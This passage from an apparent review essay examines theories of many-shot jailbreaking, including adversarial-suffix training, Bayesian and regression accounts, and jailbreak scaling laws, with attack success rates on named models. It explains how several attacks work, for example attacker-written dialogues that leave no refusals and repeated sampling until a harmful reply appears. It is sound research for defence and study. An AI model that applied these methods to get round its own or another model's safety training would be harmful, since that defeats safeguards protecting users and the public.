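Fu, Ding and colleagues used this theory to derive a result about jailbreaks, then tested it on language models. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (NeurIPS 2025) deals with adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a harmful request. A developer can train a model to refuse requests with such suffixes attached, but searching for long ones takes a lot of computing, so Fu and colleagues asked how long the suffixes in training need to be.

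In their theoretical version, a one-layer linear self-attention model sees N ordinary regression examples followed by M more whose inputs an attacker has shifted, each by a limited amount, to make the final prediction as wrong as possible. Exact training on such prompts is too hard to solve, so Fu and colleagues solved it for an upper bound on the loss. They then proved that the trained model's error under attack is at most of the order of

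d + d²/N + N² M_test² / M_train⁴

where M_train is the number of shifted examples in training and M_test the number in the later attack. Only the last term depends on the attack's length, and doubling M_train offsets a fourfold increase in M_test. Resistance to an attack of length M should thus require training at a length proportional only to √M. The result is a ceiling on the error, so the true error could follow some other pattern underneath it.

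Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion weights on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (M_train) and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens (M_test). When the attack used the same search method as the training, its success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with about 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

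The relationship was inconsistent for search methods that weren't used in training. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for one such method and zero for another. In some of these cases, training worked so well that hardly any attacks succeeded, which left little variation to correlate. Training on longer suffixes gave no extra protection against an attack that rewrites the request without adding a suffix. That attack succeeded on 84% of requests to Vicuna 7B before this training, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones.

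This is a better record than most toy theories have, since Fu and colleagues derived a relationship and then looked for it in real models. But the correlations aren't specific to the square root, because success would also correlate with M_test / M_train, or with almost any quantity that rises with the length of the attack and falls with the length of the training suffixes. Comparing several such formulas would test the theorem more sharply.

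The experiments also test suffixes rather than shots. In the theory, M is the number of altered worked examples, which sounds closer to many-shot jailbreaking, but in the language-model experiments it is the number of tokens in a suffix that needn't contain any examples. Fu and colleagues justify this change by comparing each token to an example whose label is the next token. That comparison might be adequate for suffixes, but it gives no reason to expect the square-root rule to hold for hundreds of fluent question-answer pairs.

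### Do pretrained models use gradient descent in context?

The regression theories all assume that a model trained on ordinary text learns in context roughly as a model trained on regression does. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the evidence for this is weak. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task from the much stronger claim that pretraining produces such weights and that they work this way on every task. Studies of regression support the weaker claim, but readers have tended to take them as support for the stronger one.

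Part of their argument is about the weights. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the 2022 construction would require some matrices to have zeros in more than 99.99% of their entries. LLaMA's matrices are nowhere near that sparse. The construction also includes a factor of one over the number of examples, and it is unclear how fixed weights could contain a number that changes from prompt to prompt.

Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent behave. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When LLaMA 7B was given eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than they did under versions of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. The researchers then compared fine-tuning the model on one to eight examples with putting the same examples in the prompt.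 The ten most likely next tokens under the two methods overlapped less than they did between two prompts with the examples shuffled. Learning from the prompt was also usually more accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

Defenders of the gradient-descent view have some answers. The 2022 study used hand-set weights, but it also included transformers trained on regression, and these behaved as the construction says. Bordelon and colleagues have since shown mathematically that, at least for linear attention, training leads to a general gradient-descent procedure when prompts vary enough in their structure. Fine-tuning LLaMA's own weights is also a poor substitute for the process in the theory, which is descent on a small model represented inside the large one. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning single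 layers, but they acknowledge not being able to search all the possible parts of the network. They also concede that a claim covering every model and every task may be too strong, and conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

The evidence so far suggests that in-context learning in pretrained models isn't exactly equivalent to ordinary gradient descent, though it may loosely resemble it. The sensitivity to order is also a problem for the averaging model, because a plain average of independent summaries doesn't depend on their order either. But Anil and colleagues shuffled their shots and averaged the NLL over many prompts, so their curves could follow an averaging law even if individual prompts didn't. LLaMA's sensitivity to the order of eight examples might also fade with a hundred, which researchers could check by reordering the shots in one long prompt.

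## The Bayesian account: examples as evidence about a hidden task

The Bayesian account describes how far the information in the examples should shift the beliefs of a learner that does not know which task it faces. Unlike the averaging and regression theories, it does not specify how a transformer might turn those examples into an answer.

### Working out the source of a document

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the account its standard form in 2021, in *An explanation of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference*. They started by observing that a document usually has the same source throughout. A page that opens like a recipe continues like one, so a model predicts text better if it recognizes early what kind of document it is continuing. The model uses the same skill on a prompt full of examples. "Tokyo: yen" and "Warsaw: zloty" look like the start of a list of currencies,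 in which "rupee" follows "Delhi:".

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over every task it might be facing:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task) × P(task | prompt)

The first factor is what the learner has already learned about each task. The examples change only the second factor, the posterior. On this view, a prompt selects a task from the model's training and teaches the model nothing new. A jailbreak would then work by eliciting behaviour the model learned from its pretraining text.

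To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning) from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and shows only one symbol at each step. Inferring the states from the symbols is like guessing the weather from colleagues' umbrellas in a windowless office. Each GINC document is a long string of meaningless symbols generated by one of five hidden Markov models, which differ in their probabilities of moving between states.

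A test prompt joins several short strings from the same source with a separator, and the network has to predict the last symbol of the final string. The jump at each separator is unlikely under all five sources, which makes the true source harder to infer. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal learner still converges on the right prediction as examples accumulate, provided the sources differ enough for the useful evidence to outweigh the misleading evidence. Small transformers trained on GINC improved with more examples and with longer ones. So did LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, which is hard to explain if attention heads cause the improvement. The improvement disappeared when the training data came from only one source.

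This work appeared more than two years before the paper on many-shot jailbreaking. Readers could have derived the direction of the effect from it, but not how the effect changes with the number of examples, because the theorem describes only the limit of infinitely many examples.

### How each example shifts the odds

The curve follows from Bayes' rule and a few assumptions. Take two hypotheses about the dialogue in a prompt: it comes from a source in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, or from one in which the assistant refuses. The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. One shot changes them like this:

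new odds = old odds × P(shot | complying source) / P(shot | refusing source)

If the shots are independent once the source is fixed, these ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

log-odds after n shots = log prior odds + n r

where r is the average logarithm of the ratio. The probability of the complying source is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve as n grows.

Suppose safety training leaves the prior odds of the complying source at one in a million, and each shot doubles them. Ten shots bring the odds to about one in a thousand, and fifteen to about one in thirty. The transition point comes at about 20 shots, since 2^20 is roughly a million. By 25 shots the complying source has a probability of 97%. If the developer makes the behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start, with prior odds of one in a billion, the attacker needs only about ten more shots to reach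 the transition point.

### A theorem from the year before the attack

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turned this arithmetic into a theorem about jailbreaks in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their preprint is dated 21 April 2023, about a year before Anil and colleagues published their results.

The theorem treats a model's text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one. The ill-behaved component has a prior weight p (α in the paper), which can be tiny but not zero. Behaviour is scored from −1 to 1, and the ill-behaved component's average score must stay below some negative value after every possible prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence sampled from the ill-behaved component raises the log-odds in its favour by more than β on average, however long the text already is.

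Under those assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's score to within ε of that negative value, or below it, and its length in sentences is

(log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

The proof builds the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved component. The first term in the prompt length is the amount needed to offset that component's low prior, and the other two cover the remaining shift toward ill-behaved output. Because the prior p enters through a logarithm, even a very small p adds little to the length.

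Wolf and colleagues conclude in their ICML slides that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". This claim is stronger than the theorem. For example, a model might produce a rude sentence one time in a million, at random, regardless of the preceding text. No prompt could make rudeness more likely, even though its probability is nonzero. The theorem does not cover this model because the model has no persistently rude component for a prompt to bring out. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts mathematically, so applying the theorem to a real model requires evidence that one part stays bad and stays recognisable. That evidence is indirect.

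Wolf and colleagues looked for such evidence in Llama models. Nobody can extract an ill-behaved component from a finished model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements expressing an undesirable trait and used the copy as a stand-in. From experiments like this they estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/p) at 18 to 30, which means prior weights between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. When they fed text from the stand-in to the original chat model, its replies began to express one trait after roughly three sentences, close to the figure from their fitted curve.

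They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. They conjecture that safety training lowers the prior weight of bad behaviour but makes each bad sentence count for more. Prompt format confounds the comparison, though, because the chat model's prompts used its conversation markers and the pretrained model's used plain line breaks.

The theorem arguably predicted the direction of the effect in advance, since it implies that suppressed behaviour returns as the right kind of prompt gets longer. Another result in the paper fits the design of the later attack. In a real conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the prompt and count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more to offset them. In a many-shot prompt, there are no refusals to offset because the attacker writes both sides.

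The formula gives a sufficient prompt length, but a shorter prompt might work. A model's resistance doesn't count against the theorem unless someone has measured p and β for that model. GPT-OSS-20B stayed near its starting rate of compliance in Dai and Patel's tests, but a very small p, a small β or the absence of any ill-behaved component would each explain that. Existing estimates suggest that a handful of sentences is enough, whereas Claude 2.0 began to comply only after dozens of shots. This difference doesn't refute the theorem, because the models, behaviours and prompts all differ, but it may mean that an ordinary harmful shot carries much less evidence than text generated for the purpose, or that the evidence from successive shots is not fully additive.

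### Why independent evidence does not give a power law

The shape of the curve is a bigger difficulty. Suppose, for simplicity, that a complying assistant always gives the harmful answer and a refusing one never does. The NLL of that answer is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the assistant is the complying one. If the prior odds of this are one in a million and double with each shot, the NLL is 13.8 at 0 shots, 6.9 at 10, 0.67 at 20 and 0.0009 at 30. Past the transition point, the NLL halves with each further shot, so it approaches zero exponentially.

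A power law has a constant slope on log-log axes. Here the curve falls more and more steeply, with a slope of about 1 at 10 shots, 10 at 20 and 21 at 30. Anil and colleagues followed the psychopathy items well past the transition point, far enough to see such a steepening, but they reported power laws.

The curve stretches out only if later shots provide less evidence than earlier ones. Suppose the odds have doubled √n times after n shots. Twenty doublings then take about 400 shots and thirty take about 900, so an attacker facing a thousandfold smaller prior needs 500 extra shots instead of ten. Convergence is slower, but it still doesn't follow a power law, because the slope on log-log axes keeps steepening. A true power law requires the log-odds to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, which means that the odds themselves grow as a power of n. The table compares the three cases.

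| Growth of the odds with n shots | Transition point, prior odds of one in a million | Transition point, prior odds of one in a billion | Fall of the NLL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double n times | 20 | 30 | Exponential |
| Double √n times | 400 | 900 | Slower than exponential, faster than any power law |
| Grow as n³ | 100 | 1,000 | Power law with slope 3 |

An appendix in the June 2024 version of Wolf and colleagues' paper considers evidence that weakens with each sentence. If the evidence in the nth sentence shrinks as 1/n^η, with η between 0 and 1, the total grows without limit as n^(1−η), so a long enough prompt still overcomes the model's prior. Setting η = ½ gives the square-root case. The paper does not cover η = 1, where the total grows as log n and a power law appears. If η is above 1, the total is bounded, and a strong enough prior would withstand a prompt of any length.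 That version appeared two months after the many-shot results, so the appendix is weaker evidence of foresight than the original theorem.

Fading evidence can be perfectly Bayesian. The exponential curve comes from assuming a short list of sharply different sources, and a learner might instead be uncertain about a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that this assistant grants. Suppose its starting belief is worth 1 past compliance and 99 past refusals. After n further compliances, the textbook Bayesian estimate of the chance of another is

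(1 + n) / (100 + n)

That is 1% at the start, 50% at 98 shots and 90% at 900. The remaining gap to 100% is 99/(100 + n), so for long prompts the NLL falls as 1/n, a power law with α = 1. The shots are still independent given the rate, but each one shifts the estimate less than the one before because the learner has already seen more like it. With 999 past refusals instead of 99, the transition point moves to 998 shots. If the prior is ten times smaller, the attacker needs about ten times as many examples, whereas on the two-source model they would need only three or four more.

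So the advice to a developer depends heavily on which Bayesian model is right, and Bayes' rule does not settle that. The gap of 99/(100 + n) is a bounded power law with α = 1, which Anil and colleagues' marker route and the simplest regression model also produce. Because three quite different accounts predict the same curve, finding it in a language model would not favour any of them over the others.

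Averaging over prompts could also produce a power law. If some prompts carry strong evidence per shot and others weak, each prompt's curve can fall exponentially toward zero while the average falls much more slowly. For example, if the decay rates r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of e^(−rn) after n shots is close to 1/n. Anil and colleagues' curves are averages over many random prompts, so they can't rule out this explanation.

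### A learned rate of evidence

Arora and colleagues turned the Bayesian account into a formula that researchers can fit to a measured curve. In its simplest form there are two tasks, the one that the examples illustrate and an alternative. The probability of the next example after n shots is

P(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(kn) + ρ₂P₂^(kn)]

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior weights of the two tasks, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities they assign to each example. The efficiency coefficient k (K in the original, where it is unrelated to the floor) lets a shot count as more or less than one full update, since a shot may contain many tokens and some shots are more informative than others.

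If P₁ is 0.8 and P₂ is 0.4, each shot doubles the odds when k = 1. When k = 0.1, doubling them takes ten shots, and the transition points of 20 and 30 become 200 and 300. The coefficient brings the theory much nearer to the prompt lengths that worked on Claude 2.0, but it does not change the curve's shape. The log-odds still rise linearly with n, and the curve still approaches its limit exponentially. That limit is P₁, so the law has a floor of −log 0.8, or 0.22, in this example.

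The derivation assumes that all the examples in a prompt are identical, as though the attacker repeated one question and answer n times. Without this assumption, the formula would have to average over every possible mix of strong and weak examples and would have no simple form. Arora and colleagues point out that other laws for average behaviour, including the power law, make the same simplification. This is a fair point, but the simplification matters more for a law whose parameters are meant to be interpreted. In a real prompt with varied shots, the fitted k reflects the variation between shots and the overlap between them, as well as the amount of evidence in each.

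On GINC, where they trained their own small transformers, the coefficient behaved roughly as its name suggests. It rose with the length of each example, especially in the larger models, as expected if longer examples carry more evidence.

Arora and colleagues also had to cut the number of free parameters. The full law gives every task its own probability for every other task's examples, which for five sources makes 31 parameters including k. They reduced these to 16 by merging most of them. The full version fitted complete curves slightly better, with an error of 0.0269 against 0.0279, but its error was almost four times larger in forecasts from the first 5% of the points (0.182 against 0.049). The full version is closest to the theorem but overfits badly, and the reduced version owes part of its success to a practical shortcut. The Bayesian law has a mixed record against the power law and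 other rivals, and Arora and colleagues claim only that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how real models behave.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, changed the shape as well as the rate. They combined examples with activation steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity while it runs. A steering vector for psychopathy, for instance, is the model's average activity on answers that match the trait minus its average activity on answers that don't. Adding m times this vector to the model's activity makes the trait more likely when m is positive and less likely when m is negative.

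Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior and the shots as evidence. Their closed form for the log-odds of the trait after N shots is

log-odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

where b is the starting log-odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α set how fast evidence accumulates. The transition point is the N at which the log-odds reach zero:

N\* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

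For example, with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model switches behavior at 36 shots. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this to 16 shots, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues based the exponent 1 − α on an empirical pattern rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. Every shot in these experiments matches the trait, so if the shots were independent, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But Anil and colleagues, among others, had found that the NLL of successive examples tends to follow a power law. Bigelow and colleagues assumed such a power law, summed it over N examples, and used the result to discount the evidence. The slower growth is therefore an after-the-fact fit. It is also slightly inconsistent with the assumed power law, because log-odds that grow as N^(1−α) make the NLL fall faster in the long run than that law predicts.

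Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets of 1,000 questions each: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each yes-or-no question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. "Yes" matches the trait in half of the questions and "no" in the other half, so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as checks. For each dataset and model, they averaged the results of 100 random prompts at every combination of 25 prompt lengths (0 to 128 shots) and 29 steering strengths. They then fitted only four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to the resulting 725 averages.

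The predictions for held-out data correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five datasets. Predicted and actual transition points correlated at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula was also accurate for Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the traits after only a few examples (r = 0.98), and for a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news (0.96). It was less accurate for traits that the model already favoured (0.87).

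Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, usually three neighbouring ones at a time, and every fit included all 25 prompt lengths. The result shows that measuring the effect of examples at some steering strengths makes it possible to predict the effect at others, but not that measurements at 16 shots can predict the effect at 128, which is the forecast a developer worried about many-shot jailbreaking would want. The correlations are also a weak check on the tail of the curve, because they compare raw probabilities. Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.999% are nearly equal, but their NLLs differ by a factor of 100.

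The main test here is additivity. If steering changes only the prior, it should shift the curve without changing γ or α, so one pair of values should fit all 29 steering strengths. This prediction could easily have failed, but it held up well at moderate strengths. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no, regardless of the number of shots. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another small model.

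However, additivity would also appear in any non-Bayesian system that sums separate influences into a score and converts the score into a probability with an S-shaped function. Language models compute the probability of "yes" over "no" in much this way. The fit also cannot distinguish a changed prior from a fixed amount of extra evidence, because both add a constant to the log-odds.

The yes/no format suits the theory because the probability of one word directly represents the belief in the trait. The NLL of Anil and colleagues' long harmful answers depends mostly on wording, so extending the formula to them would require a separate measure of the choice to comply.

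### The martingale test

A good curve fit doesn't show that models update by Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this more directly in *Is in-context learning in large language models Bayesian? A martingale perspective*. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a Bayesian's predictions have this property when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model has seen some flips of a coin and gives heads a 70% chance on the next flip. If the model generates that flip itself, adds it to the prompt and predicts again, its average prediction over many repetitions should still be 70%, because the generated flip adds no information about the coin.

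If the model moves to 75% after generating heads, it has to fall to about 58% after generating tails, because 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 58% ≈ 70%. If it falls only to 65%, the average rises to 72%, and the model has in effect learned from data it made up. Falck and colleagues found violations of this kind in experiments with simple data such as coin flips. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian inference requires, and they concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

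That is hard to dispute as a verdict on exact Bayesian inference. Shen and colleagues' experiments provide further evidence against exact inference, since LLaMA 7B was sensitive to the order of examples, which a Bayesian who takes the examples to be independent would ignore. Defenders have mostly fallen back on the weaker claim that models approximate Bayesian inference. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough coin flips can make LLMs act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a skewed prior for how a coin will land but then update broadly in line with Bayes' rule, so most of the error comes from the prior. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages over many prompts better than the raw results. They compare this to findings that people's individual judgements can be poor while the average of many is close to optimal.

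The many-shot curves depend only on average behaviour, so a Bayesian theory could still explain them even if the model violated it on single prompts. The theory would then describe only average behaviour, and its "prior" and "evidence" would be labels for fitted quantities until someone showed that they correspond to something inside the model.

The discount on evidence is part of the same dispute. A learner that treats shots as independent but counts each at less than full value fails the martingale test, though often by a small margin. Suppose two sources are equally likely, and one produces "yes" 80% of the time and the other 40%. If a learner counts the next answer at half its value, then by its own predictions its belief in the first source will fall on average from 50% to 49.8%. But if later shots carry less evidence because they repeat earlier ones, the slow growth is correct Bayesian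 reasoning and the learner should pass the test. Running the test on yes/no persona prompts like those Bigelow and colleagues used would help to separate the two explanations.

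## The case that the theories were fitted afterwards

Everyone who has fitted a formula to the many-shot curve already knew roughly what the curve looked like. Sceptics think a good fit is therefore almost no evidence for a theory, because a researcher who knows the result can usually find assumptions that lead to it. The averaging, regression and Bayesian theories start from different assumptions, yet each can produce a smooth decline that flattens out, so the curve isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

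### Four formulas for one curve

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who were arguing for the Bayesian view. They compared four formulas for the NLL after n shots:

| Formula | NLL after n shots | Free parameters per task |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | C n^(−α) + K | 3 |
| Bounded power law | C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K | 4 |
| Logistic | C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K | 4 |
| Bayesian | Minus the log of a weighted average over two tasks | 3, plus one shared by all tasks |

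The logistic formula is not derived from a theory of learning. Arora and colleagues included it because, like the bounded power law, it levels off for both very short and very long prompts.

For interpolation, they fitted a formula to the whole curve. For extrapolation, they fitted it to the early points and scored it on the rest. An extra parameter usually helps interpolation, because it lets the fitted curve follow wobbles in the data. It often hurts extrapolation, because the wobbles in the early points don't continue. The errors below are fractions of the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical miss of 5% of that average. Each error is an average over small transformers of five depths (3 to 16 layers), all trained on the artificial GINC data.

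| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| All of it (interpolation) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Supporters of the Bayesian formula cite its lead when forecasting from 5% of the curve, but that lead is gone by 10%. The results also varied with model depth. The formula still forecast best from 10% and 20% of the curve on the models with 3 and 4 layers, but at least one rival beat it at both points on the models with 8, 12 and 16 layers. That trend is not encouraging for the formula's accuracy on commercial models. However, commercial models have far more layers than any of these, so the trend may not extend to them.

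Arora and colleagues then tested seven real models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and a many-shot version of HarmBench. For each combination of model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled the context window and discarded the last tenth of each, where many models deteriorate. On HarmBench they measured the probability that the reply opens with "Here is how", which reflects the choice between complying and refusing more closely than the negative log-likelihood of a whole answer does.

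The logistic formula, which has no theory behind it, had the lowest average error at 0.160, followed by the Bayesian formula at 0.163, the bounded power law at 0.164 and the plain power law at 0.168. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic formula's lead over the Bayesian was. The Bayesian formula's small advantage over the power law comes from a single case, HarmBench on Gemma 7B (0.42 against 0.63), and without that case the two are level.

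HarmBench also accounts for almost two-thirds of the Bayesian formula's total error. The formula's error on HarmBench ranged from 0.19 on Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 on Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. On the personality tests it never exceeded 0.11. The four formulas mostly miss HarmBench by similar amounts, which suggests that the data are too scattered for any smooth curve to fit. Still, HarmBench is the dataset closest to many-shot jailbreaking, and the formulas fit it worst.

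These were all interpolation tests. Arora and colleagues report no extrapolation for the real models, so the claim that the Bayesian formula forecasts better currently rests on artificial data. They concede in their discussion that they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that Bayesian laws "accurately predict" when suppressed behaviour will return.

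They also argue that the toy model of attention by Anil and colleagues must be wrong, because it predicts a plain power law, whereas formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. That argument works against the derivation that uses averaging, but not against the one that uses the start-of-sequence marker, which leads to the bounded formula.

### A slope that depends on the formula

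If researchers can't tell the formulas apart, the numbers they read off them are uncertain as well. Anil and colleagues' main finding about model size, that larger models have steeper slopes, conflicts with the formula that they fitted to an older family of models. They call it a double scaling law:

NLL(n, N) = C₁ (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + C₂ (1 + N/N_c)^(−β)

Here N is the number of weights in the model, which affects only the second term, the floor. The formula has six parameters for the whole model family. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, where it fits well, the formula gives the number of extra examples a smaller model would need to reach any target NLL.

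A difference in floors can easily look like a difference in slopes. For example, a large and a small model might both have C = 10 and α = 0.5, but floors of 0 and 2 respectively. At 1 shot their NLLs are 10 and 12, and at 100 shots they are 1 and 3. A straight line through each pair on log-log axes gives a slope of 0.5 for the large model and 0.3 for the small one, as though the large model learned faster. A fit that estimates the floor accurately would avoid this mistake, but it needs prompts long enough for the curve to bend.

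The choice between the two readings matters for safety. If the floors differ, the small model never gives the shown answer a probability above about 14% (e^(−2)), however long the prompt. If the slopes differ, both models eventually give the shown answer, but the small one needs a longer prompt. Floors probably don't explain everything, because the double law failed on the psychopathy items, where the NLL falls so close to zero that there is little room for a floor. But the finding that larger models learn bad behaviour faster depends on the task and the formula, so a theory built to reproduce it might be reproducing a result that isn't general.

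Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, disagree with Anil and colleagues about whether the decline continues. In their tests, harmful examples jailbroke the open models Vicuna 7B and Starling 7B, but not the Llama models. On the Llama models, the examples raised the probability of a harmful output, but it then levelled off. The researchers concluded that those models were safe even with a very large number of examples, and noted that this contradicted other work from the same period.

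The plateau can't be a general property of Llama models, since Ackerman and Panickssery later got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with a substantial share of harmful requests after 28 to 48 examples. The NLL may also have been falling so slowly that it looked flat. With a slope of 0.08, roughly what Claude 2.0 showed on long harmful answers, doubling the number of shots lowers the NLL by only about 5%.

Sceptics find it telling that a plateau hardly counts against the theories. All of them allow the curve to level off, and none predicted in which models it would do so, or where.

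### Averages that look like power laws

The power law may also come from averaging over requests that behave differently. The clearest demonstration involves another kind of attack, in which the attacker sends the same request repeatedly and needs only one harmful reply. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Researchers who averaged over many requests nonetheless found power laws, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains them by how p varies between requests.

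Suppose an attacker has 1,000 requests. On 900 of them each attempt has a 10% chance of success, on 90 it has a 1% chance, on nine a 0.1% chance, and on the last one a 0.01% chance. This is how many requests, on average, are still unanswered:

| Attempts on each request | 900 easy requests (10%) | 90 harder (1%) | 9 very hard (0.1%) | 1 hardest (0.01%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 314 | 81 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 405 |
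| 100 | 0.02 | 33 | 8.1 | 0.99 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.004 | 3.3 | 0.90 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Every column falls exponentially, but between 10 and 10,000 attempts the total falls about tenfold for each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with a slope of about 1. This happens because, as each group drops out, a smaller and harder group makes up most of the total.

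Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for a large number of attempts k, the average failure rate follows a power law with slope b if the density of requests with a very small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests put to several commercial systems and Llama 3 8B. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, at its own rate, and the averages followed power laws except on Llama 3 8B, where the average fell faster than any power law. The attack on that model had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so the test set had no tail of very hard requests.

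The same arithmetic could produce the power law in the number of shots, as the two-source Bayesian model allows. The slope of Anil and colleagues' averages would then reflect the mix of requests in the test set. Refitting without the slowest requests would test this, because the slope should become much steeper if averaging produced the power law.

Still, the two kinds of growth have different causes. When an attacker repeats a request, the prompt stays the same and each attempt is an independent draw, so the exponential for a single request follows from elementary probability. Adding shots changes the prompt, and with it the probability of a harmful reply. That change need not be exponential for any one request, and Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that it is. Averaging across requests therefore explains the power law for repeated attempts, but is only one candidate explanation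 for shots.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, also studied repeated attempts, this time with text added to the request to weaken the model's refusals. For a large number of attempts k, they derive

share of requests still safe ≈ A k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

where A is a constant, ν describes how many requests are close to the safest, and μ is set by the safest requests themselves. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and a power law remains. If even the safest has some chance of failing on each attempt, the exponential eventually dominates. On Llama 3.2 3B, an adversarial suffix lowered the highest probability of a safe reply to about 0.9, and 0.9^100 is roughly one in 38,000, so a hundred attempts are enough for the exponential to take over. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even under attack.

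*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exponential part. In its experiment with 10,000 attempts, the power law held up to about 1,000 attempts and was then replaced by an exponential, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in the test. The last two rows of the table show this effect, since the total has to follow the hardest request's own exponential once only that request is left. A larger test set would show whether this explanation is right, because the change should come later if the size of the set causes it and at the same point if the attack has left no request safe.

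*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) traces the smooth decline of a model's training loss mainly to the model learning different tokens at different times. This suggests that smooth averages over uneven individual changes are common in this field. So a researcher who finds a power law in an average has learned little about the process that produced it.

### A regularity that was already known

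Another difficulty for the theorists is that an earlier measurement had already pointed to the shape of the many-shot curve, without a toy theory. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) plots a model's loss on each token (its average NLL) against the token's position in a 1,024-token context. The loss falls as a power law in position, and larger models improve more quickly over the early tokens. The paper suggests two possible causes, power-law correlations in language itself or some general feature of the architecture and its training, and states that it lacks a solid theory of any of its scaling laws.

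Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported the same pattern, with a floor on the loss, for language and for the frames of a video. The pattern did not appear for images, where the loss was highest at the first pixels and near the centre. The pattern changed with the data, which favours the first explanation.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended the measurement to 32,768 tokens on modified Llama 2 models of four sizes. They fitted

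loss = (a/c)^β + γ

where c is the length of the context and each size of model has its own a, β and γ. On the 70-billion-weight model, doubling the context multiplied the part of the loss above the floor by about 0.7, which makes β roughly 0.5. Larger models had a larger β.

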